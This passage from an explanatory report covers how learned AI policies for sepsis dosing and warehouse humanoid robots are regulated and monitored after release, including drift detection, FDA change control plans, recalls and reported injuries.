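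The 2026 amendments to the AI Act do not clearly settle whether a robot's balancing policy is a safety component. Under the new definition, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to reduce risks to people, or if its failure would endanger them. A balancing policy seems to meet the second condition, but the law's explanatory text emphasises intended purpose and excludes AI meant only for automation from safety functions. The definition alone also does not determine whether the robot needs an outside assessment.

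The company's engineers could use TR 5469 to describe the difference between the two policies. If the light curtain and a safe distance protect people whatever the robot's arms do, the task policy has at most an indirect effect on safety. The balancing policy, however, carries out part of the stop, so the engineers would have to show that methods exist to assure it. No published standard yet gives requirements for doing so. In the US, the company could sell the robot without any regulator reviewing that evidence, and the warehouse operator would have to decide whether to accept it.

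## Changes and monitoring after release

Evidence for a sepsis policy or a warehouse humanoid describes one version of the system in one set of conditions. Zhao notes that patients, workflows, capacity and clinical standards change after release. A hospital might buy a laboratory analyser that gives slightly higher lactate readings, or start admitting more patients with heart failure. The company that makes the system will also change the software.

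The system also changes the data that people use to judge it. Suppose doctors used to give a certain kind of patient a low vasopressor dose 40% of the time, and a new policy recommends a high dose for all of them. If doctors follow 99% of its advice, the number of low doses per 1,000 such patients falls from 400 to 10. The hospital's new records provide very little evidence about whether the low dose would have been better, and a policy retrained on them will tend to repeat its earlier advice.

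### What to record

Zhao recommends monitoring the system's actions, overrides, data quality, and outcomes for different groups. The table applies this to both sectors, with illustrative examples and times.

| Record | Dosing policy | Robot | Time before a problem shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing or unusual test results | Poor lighting, camera faults | Hours to days |
| Proposed actions | High doses, sudden dose changes | Requested speeds and forces | Days |
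| Executed actions | Doses that patients received | Movements after the safety filter | Days |
| Overrides | Doctors' changes and their reasons | Filter interventions, emergency stops | Days to weeks |
| Outcomes by group | Deaths, organ failure | Injuries, near misses | Weeks to years |

Accident investigators need many of the same records. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a proposal for how hospitals should review AI failures, warns that software versions and logs may be unavailable, especially for tools that vendors control and update often.

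### Detecting drift

Drift is a gradual distribution shift, and it can be too small to stand out in any one week. A cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced for quality control in 1954, adds up small deviations over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − μ)/σ − k)

Here xₜ is the count in week t, μ is its normal average and σ its normal standard deviation. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

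Suppose a policy makes 400 recommendations a week and doctors normally override 10% of them. Then μ is 40 and σ is √(400 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 6.

| Week | Overrides | (x − μ)/σ | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 49 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 46 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 52 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 49 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 52 | 2.0 | 5.5 (alarm) |

A simple rule that flags any week more than three standard deviations above average would have missed this rise, because its threshold would be 59 overrides. With independent, normally distributed counts, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 18 years, so a hospital that watches 20 such measures would get a false alarm roughly every year. Real counts vary more than the formula assumes, because many recommendations concern the same patient or doctor, so the hospital should estimate σ from past weeks.

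The alarm does not identify the cause. Overrides might rise because the patients have changed, a new guideline has come out, or new doctors have joined. A fall in overrides also needs investigating, since the advice could have improved or doctors could be checking it less.

Zhao says that substantial drift should trigger a review, a rollback to an earlier version or a new prospective evaluation. Checking the inputs first makes sense, because staff can often find and fix faulty data quickly. If hazardous recommendations exceed a limit set in advance, the hospital should suspend the advice while it investigates. Rollback helps if an update caused the problem, but not if a new laboratory analyser did, because the old version would receive the same altered readings. Retraining takes longest, and the retrained policy needs testing before anyone uses it.

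### Why outcomes give a late warning

Suppose a change in the policy doubles the rate of serious harm from 1 to 2 in 1,000 patients. Even if a hospital knows the old rate exactly, it needs data on about 10,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At 500 sepsis patients a year, that takes 20 years. Forty such hospitals could pool their data and reach that number in six months, but the change would have harmed about ten additional patients by then. If the outcome is survival to 90 days, detection takes another three months.

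This delay weakens the case for accepting more uncertainty about generative AI before release and relying more on monitoring afterwards, which MedTech Dive reports the FDA is considering. That approach could work for frequent errors that staff notice quickly, but it would work badly for rare harms because the evidence arrives only after enough patients have suffered them.

It is also unclear who should do the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well, but "that's not always happening". She expects hospitals to vet the tools and use them responsibly.

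### Predetermined change control plans

A US manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve certain changes in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts, shown here with an invented example for a sepsis policy.

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
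| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | Retrain once a year on newer records, with the same inputs and 25 dose choices |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will manage data, retrain, test and release | Release only if at most 3% of new test patients get a sudden dose jump, and hazardous advice is no more common in any patient group than under the original version |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all changes together | Newer records reflect current care but may include few patients with heart failure |

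If 4% of test patients got a sudden jump, the company would have to record the failure and keep the old version in use.

The previous edition of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) includes an example close to dosing, in which software recommends ventilator settings and its maker plans to retrain it for patients with a particular condition. The maker can release the update without a new application if it validates the new version against patient outcomes and adverse events as the plan specifies. If it has to use a different reference standard (the method of establishing the right answer), it would need a new application, even though the plan included the retraining.

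That edition also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the version before it. Suppose the plan only required each version to be no more than 2 percentage points worse than the last. Five updates that each lost 1.5 points would all pass, for a total loss of 7.5 points. If the same limit also applied to the comparison with the original, the second update would fail.

Many changes would fall outside the sepsis plan, such as adding a third drug, treating children, or letting the policy control the pumps. FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) gives the example of a cancer-imaging system. Under its plan, the company can retrain the system to work faster, but has to apply again to use it with a different dosing regimen for the imaging drug.

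Companies have released updates under these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one for Fibresolve, which helps diagnose lung scarring. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and perform no worse than the old version in patient subgroups. A sepsis policy has no equivalent targets, because nobody knows the right dose for each patient. If its plan accepted any version with a higher estimated value on past records, every update could repeat the same confounding. The plan would be more credible if it covered changes that can be tested directly, such as reducing sudden dose jumps.

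The insulin algorithms that already have plans do not settle this. The FDA authorised plans for Tandem's Control-IQ+ in May 2025 and for a Medtronic algorithm that August. Diabeloop's DBLG2 followed in December after an eight-month review, according to FDA records. Indian Pharma Post's *Diabeloop bags FDA nod for DBLG2* quotes the company as saying that its plan covers new pumps and glucose sensors. This is useful, but it is not the same as permission to retrain a dosing policy. Under the FDA's clearance letter, a major change in intended use still requires a new application.

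Plans are also optional. FDA records list none for Insulet's Omnipod 6 algorithm, cleared in June 2026. Tandem submitted another full application for Control-IQ+ in February 2026, and the FDA cleared it about ten weeks later, this time without a plan.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the maker defines before the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

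### Could a system keep learning during use?

The 2024 guidance covers automatic updates by devices, which it calls continuous learning, and suggests that makers set limits on these updates. In practice, makers generally lock learning devices after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for managing updates. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning.

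A narrow form of learning after release could be compatible with safety requirements. For example, an insulin pump might adjust its estimate of a patient's insulin sensitivity, but only within 20% of the clinician's setting. The maker could test the algorithm across that whole range before release.

A sepsis policy that adjusted its entire neural network every night would be much harder to approve. An automatic test could check each version before morning, but it could miss unsafe ones. If every version were unsafe and the test caught 95% of them, about 18 would still go into use each year. A hospital with 500 sepsis patients a year would treat only one or two with each version, so nobody could measure each version's effect on survival. Training the policy continuously but releasing it only after a full evaluation would avoid these problems, though this would not be learning during use in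 the ordinary sense.

### Updating a fleet of robots

An update can put the same flaw into every robot in a fleet at once. Suppose a new policy causes one dangerous failure every 10,000 hours. A thousand robots that each work 20 hours a day would have two such failures a day.

The company could first send the update to ten robots. In a week they would work 1,400 hours, which gives a 13% chance of seeing the failure. Reaching a 95% chance would take 30,000 hours, or 150 days with ten robots. Releasing an update in stages limits how many people a flaw can hurt, but a short first stage is unlikely to reveal a rare flaw. The company also needs a way to restore the old version, and each robot has to reach a safe stop before it switches versions.

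After a policy update, earlier test evidence about a separate protective function, such as a light curtain that stops the robot, remains valid if the update leaves the function and its assumptions unchanged. The Siemens humanoid's light curtain had to be 1.9 metres away because the robot could take 1.1 seconds to stop. If the robot took 1.4 seconds to stop with a retrained balancing policy, the curtain would have to be 2.4 metres away, and at the old distance it would no longer protect people. The maker therefore has to measure stopping time again, even if the update was only meant to improve the robot's walking.

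Evidence about the learned policy's own failure rate transfers much less well to a new version, but old trials still help engineers choose new tests. Engineers can run the old and new policies on recorded situations and test the robot where the proposed actions differ. Like silent mode, this compares single decisions but does not show what would have happened next.

### What recalls show

In a medical device recall, the maker corrects or removes a product that has a problem. A defect can lead to a recall even if it has injured nobody, and the remedy may be a software update.

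In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recall events. Forty-three percent of those events came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

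*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a less certain link. Makers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other differences, devices with missing information about such studies had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times as high as devices with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52. Neither study shows that more clinical testing would have prevented the recalls, because companies that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways.

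Ren and colleagues also searched for incident reports in the FDA's database and for safety notices from 18 European countries. They found neither for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, so an absence of reports is weak evidence that a device works properly. About three quarters of the devices in the study were for radiology, so the results provide little evidence about treatment policies.

### Reports of injuries in surgery

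*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the device's first three or so years on the market, before its maker added machine learning in 2021, and has received at least 100 since. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most cases allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's position. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed.

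These events followed the use of TruDi, but nobody has publicly shown that the AI caused them. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. The number of reports per year rose roughly ninefold, but if surgeons also performed nine times as many operations with TruDi, the rate of reports per operation did not change. To establish the cause, investigators would need to compare the instrument's displayed position with its true position, then check whether the AI feature produced any error.

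Reuters also found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming, and even those may not concern the AI. In 16 reports, Medtronic heart monitors allegedly missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed one event, but did not fully explain what went wrong in each case.

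The FDA's database cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026), a study of devices that remove blood clots, found 8,617 reports but no count of procedures to divide them by. *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* (2026) adds that the number of reports depends partly on reporting behaviour and that several reports may describe one event. The database also misses gradual decline, which *AEGIS* says is not a reportable event, so a sepsis policy that gave slightly worse doses for months might never appear in it. Near misses may also go unreported, because clinicians are more likely to report one if they realise that AI was involved.

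### Injuries and disputes involving robots

The cause of harm was clearer in a driverless car accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise said in its recall notice that the car did this because its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The software therefore caused the dragging, though not the first collision. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, since the fault was not confined to one vehicle. It is unclear whether the faulty part of the software was learned.

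The evidence about humanoid robots is more limited. CNBC reported in November 2025 that Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, had sued the company. Gruendel alleged that Figure fired him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said it dismissed him for poor performance. The suit is evidence of a dispute about safety, but it does not establish that a learned policy injured anyone.

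The United States has no public database of workplace robot malfunctions like the FDA's for medical devices. Employers must report deaths and certain severe injuries to the federal safety agency, but they do not have to identify the software that controlled the machine. They also do not have to report near misses or minor injuries to the agency. A robot maker could therefore have few public reports either because its policy is safe or because nobody had to report the failures.
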